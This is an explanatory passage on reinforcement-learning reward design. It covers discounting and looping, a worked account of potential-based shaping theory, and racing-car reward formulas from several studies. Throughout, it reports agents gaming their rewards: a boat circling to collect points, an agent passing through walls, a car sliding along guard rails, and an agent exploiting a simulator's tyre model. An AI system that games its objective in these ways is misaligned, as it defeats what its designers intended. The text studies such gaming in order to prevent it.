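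Krakovna and colleagues also explain why such behaviour is not always a failure. If researchers use a game to test how well an algorithm maximises a given reward, exploiting a loophole is not a problem and may even be a good sign. Looping in the lagoon is a failure only if the objective is to win the race.

Other agents have found similar shortcuts. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some Atari games an agent can get the highest score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. In OpenAI's Retro Contest, an agent trained with PPO exploited a flaw in a level's walls, slipping through them to move right and score higher. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, scored its points within the game's ordinary rules.

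### Looping or finishing

An agent can prefer looping to finishing either because the scoring rule gives more points for looping or because discounting makes the later reward for finishing worth too little. In a hypothetical race, for example, a boat can circle a lagoon repeatedly and receive 300 points at the end of each 100-step circle. It can instead follow the course, which has no other targets, and receive 2,000 points for finishing after 1,000 steps.

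Without discounting, the boat completes ten circles in 1,000 steps and earns 3,000 points, against 2,000 for finishing. With γ = 0.99, endless looping is worth

300 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.99²⁰⁰ + … = 300 × 0.366 / (1 − 0.366) ≈ 173

and finishing is worth 2,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09. Stopping the loop after 1,000 steps barely changes the 173, because later circles add almost nothing.

The obvious repair is to increase the prize for finishing. The table compares the two policies over 1,000 steps, first with the original prize, then with a prize of 5,000, and then with clipping, which turns every reward into 1 whatever the prize:

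| Prize for finishing | Looping, γ = 1 | Finishing, γ = 1 | Looping, γ = 0.99 | Finishing, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 173 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 173 | 0.22 |
| Either, clipped | 10 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.00004 |

With the original prize, the scoring rule alone makes looping the better policy. A prize of 5,000 fixes the rule for episodes of 1,000 steps. If the episode lasted 2,000 steps, looping would earn 6,000 and be the better policy again, so the right prize also depends on the time limit.

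At γ = 0.99, the larger prize makes almost no difference. It would have to be about 4 million points for finishing to match the loop. Raising γ to 0.999 is more effective, but even with the 5,000-point prize, finishing has only a slightly higher discounted return than the loop (1,838 against 1,803). Clipping removes the benefit of the larger prize, so correcting the scoring rule while leaving clipping on would not change which policy is best.

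OpenAI's post about CoastRunners doesn't give the agent's discount factor, but the scoring rule was enough to cause the problem. Looping produced a higher total score than completing the course could, so an agent that maximised the undiscounted score would also have looped instead of racing normally. Discounting may have made the loop easier to learn, since its rewards came sooner than those further along the course.

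*AI Finds A Way* (2026) raises the question of whether the agent would still have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. In the invented race with the original prize, the answer depends on the discount. Without discounting, finishing is worth more than looping if each circle earns less than 200 points. With γ = 0.99, looping would be worth 0.58 even if each circle earned only one point, compared with 0.09 for finishing. A real course usually has targets along the way, which would give the boat earlier rewards for racing and weaken this effect.

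Suppose instead that the lagoon's targets never reappeared. Even with γ = 0.99, the best policy would then be to collect the 300 points once and go on to finish, because the finish would be the only reward left. But discounting would still reduce the value of the finish to only 0.09 at the start of the course. A critic's errors could easily obscure a value that small, so finishing would be hard to learn.

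Setting γ to 1 would remove the discount's effect, but Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents generally score higher when they train on discounted rewards, even though researchers judge them by the undiscounted total. A discount encourages an agent to score sooner. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, since readers may otherwise not notice that the agent was learning to maximise something other than the reported score.

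## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward added to help an agent can also make it go in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal by chance, so they gave it an extra reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish it for riding away, and the bicycle circled the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle where it rode towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

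*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) explained such failures and described a family of shaping terms, now called potential-based shaping, that avoids them.

### Forward and back on a line

Klassen's (2016) slides on that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of states with the goal at one end. Each step costs 1 point, and the step into the goal earns 100. Suppose an engineer adds 3 points for every step forward. An agent that steps forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per pair of steps. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward.

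A potential, written Φ (phi), is a number attached to each state, regardless of how the agent got there. The shaping term is the change in potential from one state to the next. Here the goal could have a potential of 0, the state before it −3, the one before that −6, and so on. A step forward still brings 3 extra points, but a step back now costs 3:

| Move | No shaping | +3 for each step forward | Potential |
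|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both | −2 | +1 | −2 |

When the shaping reward is the change in potential, going forward and back earns the same total reward as it would without shaping, because any loop ends at the potential where it started and its bonuses and penalties cancel. The potential could be minus the distance to the goal for the bicycle, and progress along the track for a racing car.

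The harm from the one-sided bonus depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50 points to an agent next to the goal, so the agent takes the 100 points for reaching the goal instead. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 500 points, and the agent never finishes. In the boat race with the larger prize, raising γ made finishing the better policy. Raising γ has the opposite effect here because the goal is close and most of the loop's rewards come much later.

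### The theorem and its proof

With discounting, the shaping term is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The γ makes the terms cancel over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_N, the discounted sum of all its shaping terms is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The first potential does not depend on what the agent does. If the last potential is 0, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount.

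Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the shaped reward is also optimal with the original one, and vice versa. The proof, as Klassen sets it out, starts from Q*(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. This function satisfies the Bellman equation, where E is the average over the possible next states and max picks the best next action:

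Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The next step is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and to add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

With Q̂(s, a) as a short name for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), this becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q̂ gives the optimal values for the shaped task. In each state, shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action, so the best action does not change.

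The same identity holds for any policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best possible return without shaping also falls 2 points short with it. For γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential there be 0.

The second half of the theorem is that any shaping term that is not potential-based makes a worse policy optimal for some combination of dynamics and original rewards. An engineer who knows nothing about the dynamics can therefore rely only on potential-based terms. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by proving that these are still the only safe additive terms even if the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of dynamics.

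A shaping term that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. The one-sided bonus of 3 points is an example, because with γ = 0.99 the best policy on the line is still to walk to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, a wider set than potential shaping. This description helps only an engineer who already knows a lot about the task's optimal values, and in that case there may be little left to learn.

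The guarantee also limits what a potential can do. If designers want a car to steer more smoothly than the original reward requires, a potential cannot make smoother steering optimal. They have to add a term for smoothness to the reward itself, as ordinary rewards for walking include penalties on effort.

### Where the speed-up comes from

The ideal potential is V*(s), the optimal return from each state. The shaped value of the best action is then 0 in every state and that of any other action is negative, so the agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead. An engineer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of V* may be enough for a useful potential.

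Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point per step, and 80% of its moves went in the intended direction while the rest went in a random one. They estimated V* as minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a 10 × 10 grid the start is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. They tried this potential at full and half strength. In a second grid the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. They report in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that such potentials substantially reduced learning time.

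*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains such gains by comparing two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return, or Q-value, for each action in each state. One agent receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but its initial Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts. Since Φ(s) raises the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, the two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities under all common rules, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value.

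On the line, an agent four steps from the goal would start with a Q-value of −12 for both directions. If it steps forward, it receives a reward of −1 and reaches a state with a value of −9, so the target is −10. If it steps back, the target is −1 − 15 = −16. These targets differ from −12 by +2 and −4, the same numbers as the shaped rewards in the table, so the agent can tell the directions apart after trying each once. Without the potential, both Q-values would start at 0 and both targets would be −1, and the agent would learn nothing about direction until it had reached the goal.

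A potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state. The knowledge in that guess speeds up learning only until the agent's experience has replaced the guess.

A poor guess can slow learning down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if an agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time it takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, this time grows only polynomially. An agent with low initial values may settle on the first action that turns out better than its guess. With high initial values, the estimate for each action it tries drops below those for untried actions, so the agent tries those too. Adding a constant to the potential can therefore affect exploration, even though it doesn't change how the potential ranks states.

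Wiewiora's proof covers tabular learning, but similar algebra works for DDPG. Suppose the critic's output is Φ(s) + N(s, a), where N is a neural network, and the target critic has the same form. Training this critic on the original reward is the same as training N alone on the shaped reward. The actor's updates are also identical, because they use the critic's gradient with respect to the action, and Φ(s) does not depend on the action.

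A potential therefore cannot remove the fixed point that Matheron and colleagues found in DDPG, in which the actor always moves away from the reward and the critic is flat around the actor's action. Once the critic has correctly learned this actor's returns, shaping only shifts its values by Φ(s), so its slope with respect to the action is still zero. A step towards the reward earns a bonus, but the actor's later steps away from it cancel that bonus. Shaping could still help before the critic has converged, by pushing the actor towards the reward. That may often be enough, because the runs that found a reward early did not get stuck.

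### Endings, discounting and critics

The potentials cancel completely only if the final one is 0. Suppose a car's original reward is −10 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and an engineer uses its speed in metres per second as the potential. Without discounting, a car that starts from rest and hits a wall at 50 metres per second collects 50 − 10 = 40 points, while one that is still on the road at 20 metres per second when the episode ends collects 20, so crashing becomes the better policy. If the engineer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the last step cancels the reward the car gained from its speed, leaving −10 for the crash and 0 for safe driving. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) deals with shaping in tasks of this kind, where episodes end.

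The right potential at a time limit depends on how the algorithm treats the limit. Some implementations treat the last step before the limit like any other and add the critic's prediction of what would have followed, so the potential should keep its normal value. If the algorithm instead treats the limit as a real ending, the potential has to drop to 0, and a car on a fast straight loses 50 points. Unless the critic observes the remaining time, it cannot predict this loss, and the returns become noisier.

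The discount factor can also give the shaping term a misleading sign. Suppose the potential is the distance covered in metres and γ = 0.99. An agent that has covered 100 metres and advances by another half metre receives 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505, a penalty for making progress. Standing still would give −1, so advancing still ranks higher. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the goal, an agent 100 metres away that retreats by half a metre receives +0.505. Calculating the returns exactly would correct for these effects, but a critic early in training has not yet learned to do so.

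Some engineers therefore leave γ out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is the same as

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part is a proper potential-based term. The second directly rewards the agent for being in a state with high potential, and equals 1% of that potential if γ = 0.99. This reward can change the optimal policy, but the incentive to deviate is small unless the potential is large compared with the original reward.

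The theorem assumes exact values, but critics only approximate them. In the earlier throttle example, one setting was worth 1.2 points more than the other. If the potential ranges over thousands of points, the critic has to represent this difference within much larger outputs, and ordinary errors can hide it. Multiplying a potential by 100 may therefore make the optimal policy much harder to learn, even though it doesn't change that policy.

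### A running humanoid

Early tests of potential-based shaping mostly used grid worlds or simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. They fixed the robot's arms and used PPO to train a policy that controlled its ten leg joints 100 times per second. The robot had to follow commands for its speed and rate of turning.

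All their agents received the same basic reward. It gave up to 10 points per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the turning rate, with penalties for jerky movements, high torques and strained joints, and −100 for failures such as tipping too far. They compared three versions:

- the basic reward alone
- the basic reward plus direct shaping, which paid the robot at every step for an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres, and legs that were symmetrical and not twisted
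- the basic reward plus the same three terms as potentials, so that the robot gained reward only when its posture improved and lost it when its posture got worse

Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. They compared the versions on the basic reward only, so that the shaping terms could not inflate the results. Training was much less stable with the discount, so they set γ to 1 in the potential terms, which gave up the exact guarantee.

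Potentials hardly sped up learning. Potentials, direct shaping and the basic reward alone all led to similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, with potentials slightly ahead. However, the final result varied less between runs with potentials, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

The small gain in speed may be partly due to PPO. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) chose SAC for their experiments because PPO usually adds up rewards over many steps before comparing them with the critic's prediction. Most of the shaping terms cancel in such a sum, so little of the shaping signal reaches the agent. The basic reward was also already dense, so a potential had less to add.

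Potentials and direct shaping differed most clearly in their sensitivity to weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, and performance changed much less with potentials. At ten times the tuned weight, the direct reward for an upright body is worth up to 50 points per step, against at most 15 for following both commands. A robot then does best by staying upright at the expense of running, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. A potential rewards the robot for getting upright but not for staying there, so a high weight distorts its behaviour less.

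The robot's height showed the same effect. With direct shaping it averaged 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 metres that the engineers had guessed and set by hand. With the potential it averaged 0.639 metres. The potential guided the robot's posture during training without holding it to the engineers' target.

Potentials did change the behaviour the robots learned. Robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance helped the robots avoid falling early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. If PPO reliably found the optimal policy, a potential would have had almost nothing to correct. In practice, the policy PPO reached depended on the early guidance, and here a potential led to a better one.

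These results come from one simulated robot, and they do not test the exact theorem because the experiments dropped the discount. Still, they suggest that an engineer who already has a direct shaping term can avoid some tuning by rewarding changes in that term instead.

### Potentials learned from data

Since V* is the ideal potential, several researchers have tried to estimate it from data instead of writing a formula. Juliani and colleagues used recordings of other agents performing the task. These can mislead if the recorded agent had sensors that the learner lacks. For example, a one-legged robot that can sense its thigh angle may time its pushes well. A learner that cannot sense this angle would see the same pushes succeed without seeing why, so it would overestimate how well they would work for it.

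Their method deliberately errs on the high side. It estimates an upper bound V̄(s) on the best return that the learner could achieve, by solving

V̄(s) = max over a of [P(a|s) × (r + γV̄(s′)) + (1 − P(a|s)) × (b + γ max V̄)]

Here P(a|s) is how often the recorded agent chose action a in state s, and r and V̄(s′) are averages from the recordings. For the times the agent chose a different action, the formula assumes the largest possible reward, b, followed by the best possible state. With continuous actions, each exact action has probability zero, so the researchers replaced several parts of the equation with neural networks and approximations. They proved that V̄ is an upper bound only for the exact equation.

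They trained SAC on six simulated tasks, hiding one or more sensor readings from the learner, for a total of 18 settings. They compared SAC without shaping, SAC with their potential, SAC with a potential learned by a standard method for recorded data (CQL), and a recurrent version of SAC, whose network remembers earlier observations. The table gives the best average return in some of the settings, over five runs each (three for recurrent SAC):

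| Robot and hidden readings | SAC | CQL potential | Upper-bound potential | Recurrent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, forward speed | 3,321 | 1,038 | 3,183 | 2,878 |
| Hopper, all joint and body angles | 304 | 557 | 305 | 460 |
| HalfCheetah, forward speed | 896 | 373 | 1,103 | 7,939 |
| Ant, one rotation speed | 3,750 | 3,190 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

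The upper-bound potential beat plain SAC in 15 of the 18 settings, though by less than 3% in five of those. Its score relative to plain SAC averaged 1.29, with a median of 1.09. Recurrent SAC averaged 1.93 because of very large gains in a few settings, but its median was 0.89. The upper-bound potential, which is learned from recordings, was therefore more dependable, but recurrent SAC's memory helped far more in settings where it could reconstruct the missing information.

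The CQL potential did worse than no shaping in 12 of the 18 settings. On Hopper with its forward speed hidden, it cut the return by more than two thirds. Course slides from Brown University (2024) say that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. That limit applies to the policy an agent would reach with unlimited training. These agents trained for a million steps, so a bad potential could still greatly reduce their return.

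Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, instead take the potential from the agent's own critic as it learns. Their agent also learns a model of its environment and plans by predicting the rewards of imagined action sequences. If the real reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an accurate reward model predicts 0 almost everywhere, so the planner has nothing to choose between. Li and colleagues train the reward model on a shaped reward with the potential

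Φ(s) = η max Q′(s, a)

where Q′ is the slowly updated target critic and η (eta) sets the strength. The potential changes as the critic learns, so the theorem applies only to each version of it while that version stays fixed.

A critic trained on hundreds of failures and one success will predict values close to zero, which would make the potential almost flat. Li and colleagues therefore bias the critic towards higher predictions by weighting underestimates (0.55) slightly more than overestimates (0.45).

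They tested the method on a real robot arm with sparse rewards. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts after about an hour of training. MoDem also plans with a learned model and uses demonstrations, but predicts the unshaped reward. DEMO³ adds rewards for task stages that engineers define by hand.

| Task | SAC | MoDem | DEMO³ | SLOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 45% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
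| Push a cube | 0% | 15% | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a cube | 0% | 35% | 20% | 65% |

With 20 attempts each, 65% and 35% are only 13 and 7 successes, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. In simulation, SLOPE also had the highest average success rates on four sets of manipulation tasks, over five runs each. It relied on demonstrations there too, so these results do not show that a potential can replace a first success.

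Li and colleagues also tested the method without the potential and the optimistic training. Performance fell sharply, but they removed both together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. When they varied η, the strength of the potential, performance was best at 1 and fell at higher values, which they attribute to shaping overshadowing the original reward. In theory, though, a fixed potential preserves the optimal policy at any strength, so the decline must come from the learning process, for example from errors in the critic, which a larger η magnifies along with the useful guidance. Similarly, Juliani and colleagues found that their potentials worked best when multiplied by 1 or less.

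## Hand-designed rewards for racing

Most engineers who write a reward for a racing car start with its speed along the track, then add a term whenever the trained agent does something they did not want. These terms often work, but some cause new problems.

### Speed and collisions

Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG in TORCS with a reward for speed along the track and a penalty of −1 for collisions. They kept the settings from their robot tasks and changed only the exploration noise. Over five runs, the total reward averaged −393, and the best run scored 1,840. With screen images instead of sensor readings, the average was −402 and the best was 1,876. Some agents could complete a circuit, while others never learned to drive sensibly.

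If the best score came from one of the five averaged runs, the other four averaged about −950. A car that moves forward without hitting anything cannot score below zero, so the cars in those runs must have collided often or driven backwards. An older version of the algorithm without target networks had the worst average (−911) but also the best single score (1,962), so the best of a few runs is a poor guide to how reliably a method works. All these scores are totals of the training reward, so they don't measure lap times.

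### Staying near the centre

Ben Lau (yanpanlau), in the blog post *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (2016), repeated the experiment and also found training unstable. He thought the agent pressed the throttle hard to maximize its reward and hit the edge of the track, which ended the episode, and that the network then got stuck with this policy.

The reward favours careful driving over reckless driving. Suppose a reckless car receives 60 per step and crashes after 50 steps, while a careful one receives 50 per step and stays on the road indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, the reckless car's return is about 2,370 and the careful car's is about 5,000. But an untrained critic predicts a return of about zero from every state, so at first it predicts almost no loss from ending an episode, while extra speed increases the reward immediately. The critic has to learn how much return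 is lost in a crash before training favours slowing down.

Lau kept the reward for forward speed, subtracted the sideways speed and added a penalty for driving far from the centre. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* used a similar reward with four terms:

R = v cos θ − a·v sin θ − b·|p| − c·v·|p|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, p is its distance from the centre line, and a, b and c are weights. The last two terms penalise distance from the centre, and the last one grows with speed. Lau's description has only three terms, so the two rewards are not identical.

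The printed formula has a flaw, probably a misprint. If the car points to one side of the track, sin θ is negative and the penalty for sideways speed becomes a bonus. With a = 1, a car angled 10 degrees to that side would earn 16% more from the first two terms than one pointing straight ahead. Taking the absolute value of sin θ fixes this.

Lau reported that his new reward made training faster and much more stable. After 2,000 episodes on one track, his agent drove on a track three times as long for three minutes before it spun and stopped. He did not compare repeated runs or lap times, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

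The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* trained alone for about 200 episodes and then raced nine computer-controlled cars, starting from fifth place. It usually took the lead within two laps, mainly by overtaking in or just after bends. Because it trained alone, it had not learned to avoid other cars. A collision penalty would not have taught it to do so unless training had also included other cars.

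The termination condition also caused problems. An episode was supposed to end when the car left the track, but sometimes the simulator did not detect this, and the car sat still for up to 60,000 steps. The replay buffer held only 100,000 transitions, so one such episode could fill more than half of it with useless data. The researchers ended these episodes by hand when they noticed them. A rule like the one Lillicrap and colleagues used, which ends an episode if the car makes no progress for 500 frames, would have done this automatically.

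### Learning to brake

Lau found braking much harder to teach than steering or accelerating, because braking immediately reduces the car's speed and therefore its reward, while the benefit comes later and only if the car can get round the bend. An agent that always crashes at the first bend covers the same distance whether it brakes or not, so its total undiscounted speed reward is the same. With discounting, braking slightly lowers the agent's return until it can steer through the bend, because the same reward arrives later.

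Exploration made this worse. If the noise applied the brake and throttle together, the car often stood still and received no reward, and the agent could get stuck in that behavior. Lau kept the reward unchanged but made exploration apply the brake only 10% of the time. The agent then learned to accelerate hard on straights and brake before turns.

In an October 2016 update, Lau reported that the reward did not need the penalty for leaving the centre of the track. Without it, the agent learned to find the apex of a turn, the point where the racing line touches the inside edge. Lau had also changed how the agent explored by then, so the penalty may have been necessary until the agent explored better.

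Another way to discourage reckless driving is to stop paying for speed above a limit. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2021), in *MADRaS*, a driving simulator built on TORCS, rewarded progress at each step with

min(1, distance covered in the step / distance covered at the target speed)

A car at or above the target speed earns a reward of 1 per step, so it gains nothing by going faster and then crashing. Completing a lap also earns a bonus equal to the car's average speed divided by the target speed.

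The cap removes most of the incentive to exceed the target speed. On a 4-kilometre lap with 50 steps per second, a target of 100 km/h and no discounting, a car driving at exactly 100 km/h earns 7,200 for progress. At 125 km/h it earns only 5,760 because it finishes sooner, while its lap bonus rises from 1 to 1.25. The reward is therefore better suited to keeping a set speed than to winning races. An agent with direct control of steering, throttle and brake completed 68% of laps on its training track, at an average of 92 km/h. Santara and colleagues did not report a comparison with an uncapped reward, so this result doesn't show how much the cap helped.

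### Sliding along the guard rail

Perot, Jaritz and colleagues (2017) trained agents to drive in the game World Rally Championship 6 using screen images and the car's speed (*End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They rejected the game's score as a reward because it was too sparse. They used A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel and uses no replay buffer.

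Earlier work with A3C had used v cos θ, the speed along the road, as the reward. With this reward, the car tended to slide along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a car pressed against it points in the right direction. The rail also steers the car round bends, which lets an agent make progress before it has learned to steer. Perot and colleagues subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

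R = v(cos θ − d)

Suppose d is 1 at the edge of the road and a car slides along the rail at 20 metres per second with θ = 0. The old reward is 20 × 1 = 20, the same as for driving along the middle of the road at that speed. The new reward is 20 × (1 − 1) = 0.

After 80 million steps, the agent with the new reward averaged 88.0 km/h and crashed 0.9 times per kilometre, while the agent with the old reward averaged 82.9 km/h and crashed 6.2 times. Neither measure depends on the reward formulas, so the new agent drove better and did not just earn more under a different scoring rule.

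The new formula penalises the racing line heavily. A car halfway to the edge at 25 metres per second earns 12.5, less than a car driving down the middle at 13 metres per second. An ideal driver would therefore go slower under the new reward than under the old one. The new reward may still be better for these agents, which were far from ideal, because the old reward's main problem was that agents easily learned to scrape along a rail and then had trouble unlearning it.

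Perot and colleagues compared two shaped rewards and reported no run that used the game's score as the reward. Their results support the claim that one hand-written formula worked better than the other, but do not show that either worked better than the score, however plausible that is.

### When progress is a potential

Many later racing rewards replace speed with progress, the change in the car's position along a reference line such as the centre line. If the car's position is s metres before a step and s′ metres after it, the reward for that step is s′ − s. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final position minus the starting position, just as speed adds up to distance.

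Speed and progress rewards are nearly the same on a straight but differ in bends. For example, a quarter-turn with a radius of 50 metres at the centre line is 78.5 metres long. A car 5 metres inside the centre line drives 70.7 metres, and one 5 metres outside drives 86.4. A speed reward adds up to the distance driven, so the outside car earns more in total. A progress reward adds up to 78.5 for either car, and the inside car earns it sooner if both go at the same speed. A progress reward therefore encourages the agent to take the shorter path, but also to cut the corner altogether.

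A progress reward is a potential-based shaping term, with position as the potential, only if it includes the discount factor and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. An engineer could add such a term to a reward for lap time without changing the optimal policy. As the only reward, it would be useless because every policy would have the same return.

Plain progress works as the main reward because it differs from a pure potential-based term. Like other potentials used without the discount, it adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)s′ at every step, where s′ is the car's distance along the track after that step. With γ = 0.99, a car that is 100 metres further along earns one extra point for that step, which rewards the agent for getting ahead early. In an episode of fixed length, the agent also keeps the reward for the distance it has covered, because the final potential isn't subtracted at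 the end.

On a circuit, the position must keep increasing from lap to lap, because resetting it to 0 at the starting line would take away a whole lap's worth of reward. An agent that observes only its place on the track therefore sees the same state again after each lap, having earned reward on the way. Such a loop was a fault for the bicycle that circled its starting point, but a racing car is supposed to drive laps.

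### Six rewards for a small racing car

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *From Navigation to Racing*, compared six rewards on simulated F1/10 cars, which are one-tenth the size of a real racing car. A conventional controller followed a precalculated path, and a network trained with TD3 adjusted its steering to avoid obstacles. Every agent received 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. Five of them also received one of these racing rewards:

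- progress along the centre line or along the path of minimum curvature, which is usually close to the fastest line
- speed along one of these two lines, minus a penalty for distance from it
- a penalty for steering

The table shows the results on one track, with the obstacles in random places on each lap:

| Racing reward | Lap time without obstacles | Lap time with obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
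|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, minimum curvature | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and distance, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and distance, minimum curvature | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

All the racing rewards produced faster laps than the sparse reward alone. The sparse reward was still enough to teach safe driving, with about 2 failures in 1,000 laps, compared with 57 for the fastest agent.

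Evans and colleagues concluded that the best reward combined speed and distance from the minimum-curvature line. This fits the lap times but not the completion rates. The choice of line also had inconsistent effects. With the progress reward and no obstacles, using the centre line gave laps more than a second faster than using the minimum-curvature line. A thousand test laps measure one trained agent precisely, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the agent were retrained, so differences of this size may be partly luck.

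The steering penalty was meant to make the car find a path of minimum curvature by itself. A path with little steering over a whole lap is usually fast, but the agent seemed to reduce its steering at each step and took the corners badly. None of the networks matched the conventional controller, which lapped in 7.2 seconds when there were no obstacles. They all kept away from the edges of the track, so they turned more sharply and slowly than they needed to.

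### Rewarding the choices of another driver

In this comparison the networks adjusted only the steering. Evans and colleagues later trained agents that chose both speed and steering from laser distance readings, without a map. They called their method trajectory-aided learning. At each step, it calculates what a conventional planner following the racing line would do in the same position, and rewards the agent for doing something similar:

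reward = 1 − |difference in speed| − |difference in steering|

The reward for matching the planner's actions was multiplied by 0.2, with negative values set to 0, and used alongside the existing rewards of 1 for a lap and −1 for a crash. This avoids Lau's problem with braking, because an agent that brakes where the planner brakes earns more at that step. The planner needs a map and the car's exact position, but only during training. The baseline reward was speed along the track minus distance from the centre.

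The advantage grew with speed. On a track called ESP, the baseline agent completed every lap when its maximum speed was 4 metres per second, half of them at 6 and none at 8. The agent with the new reward completed 60% at 6 and 40% at 8. In a second experiment at 6 metres per second, the baseline completed less than 25% of laps on three of four tracks, including ESP, and the new agent completed more than 75% on all four. Both agents' results on ESP at this speed differ between the experiments, even though each experiment averaged over five training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the new agent did better in both.

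When the baseline agent did finish a lap at 6 metres per second, it was slightly faster. It drove at almost full speed everywhere and slid through the corners, with slip angles (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) of over 30 degrees. The simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so much of this driving would not work on a real car. The baseline reward rewarded speed, and the agent gained it by exploiting the inaccurate tyre model. The agent that copied the planner slid much less, reaching about 10 degrees.

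This approach defines good driving as whatever the planner does, so an agent that found a faster line would lose reward for taking it. It would still earn the small bonus for completing a lap.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

The most successful hand-designed racing reward belongs to Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI developed for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it with a version of SAC that predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of just their average. The agent chose its steering and a combined throttle and brake setting ten times per second. Its reward was a weighted sum of these terms, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand for each track:

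| Term | What it depends on | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course | Slow driving |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course × speed squared | Cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Hitting or leaning on walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How much the tyres slide, and in what direction | Loss of control |
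| Passing bonus | Distance gained or lost on each nearby car | Following rivals without overtaking |
| Any-collision penalty | Contact with another car, regardless of fault | Contact in general |
| Rear-end and unsporting-collision penalties | Contact that is probably unacceptable | Breaches of racing etiquette |

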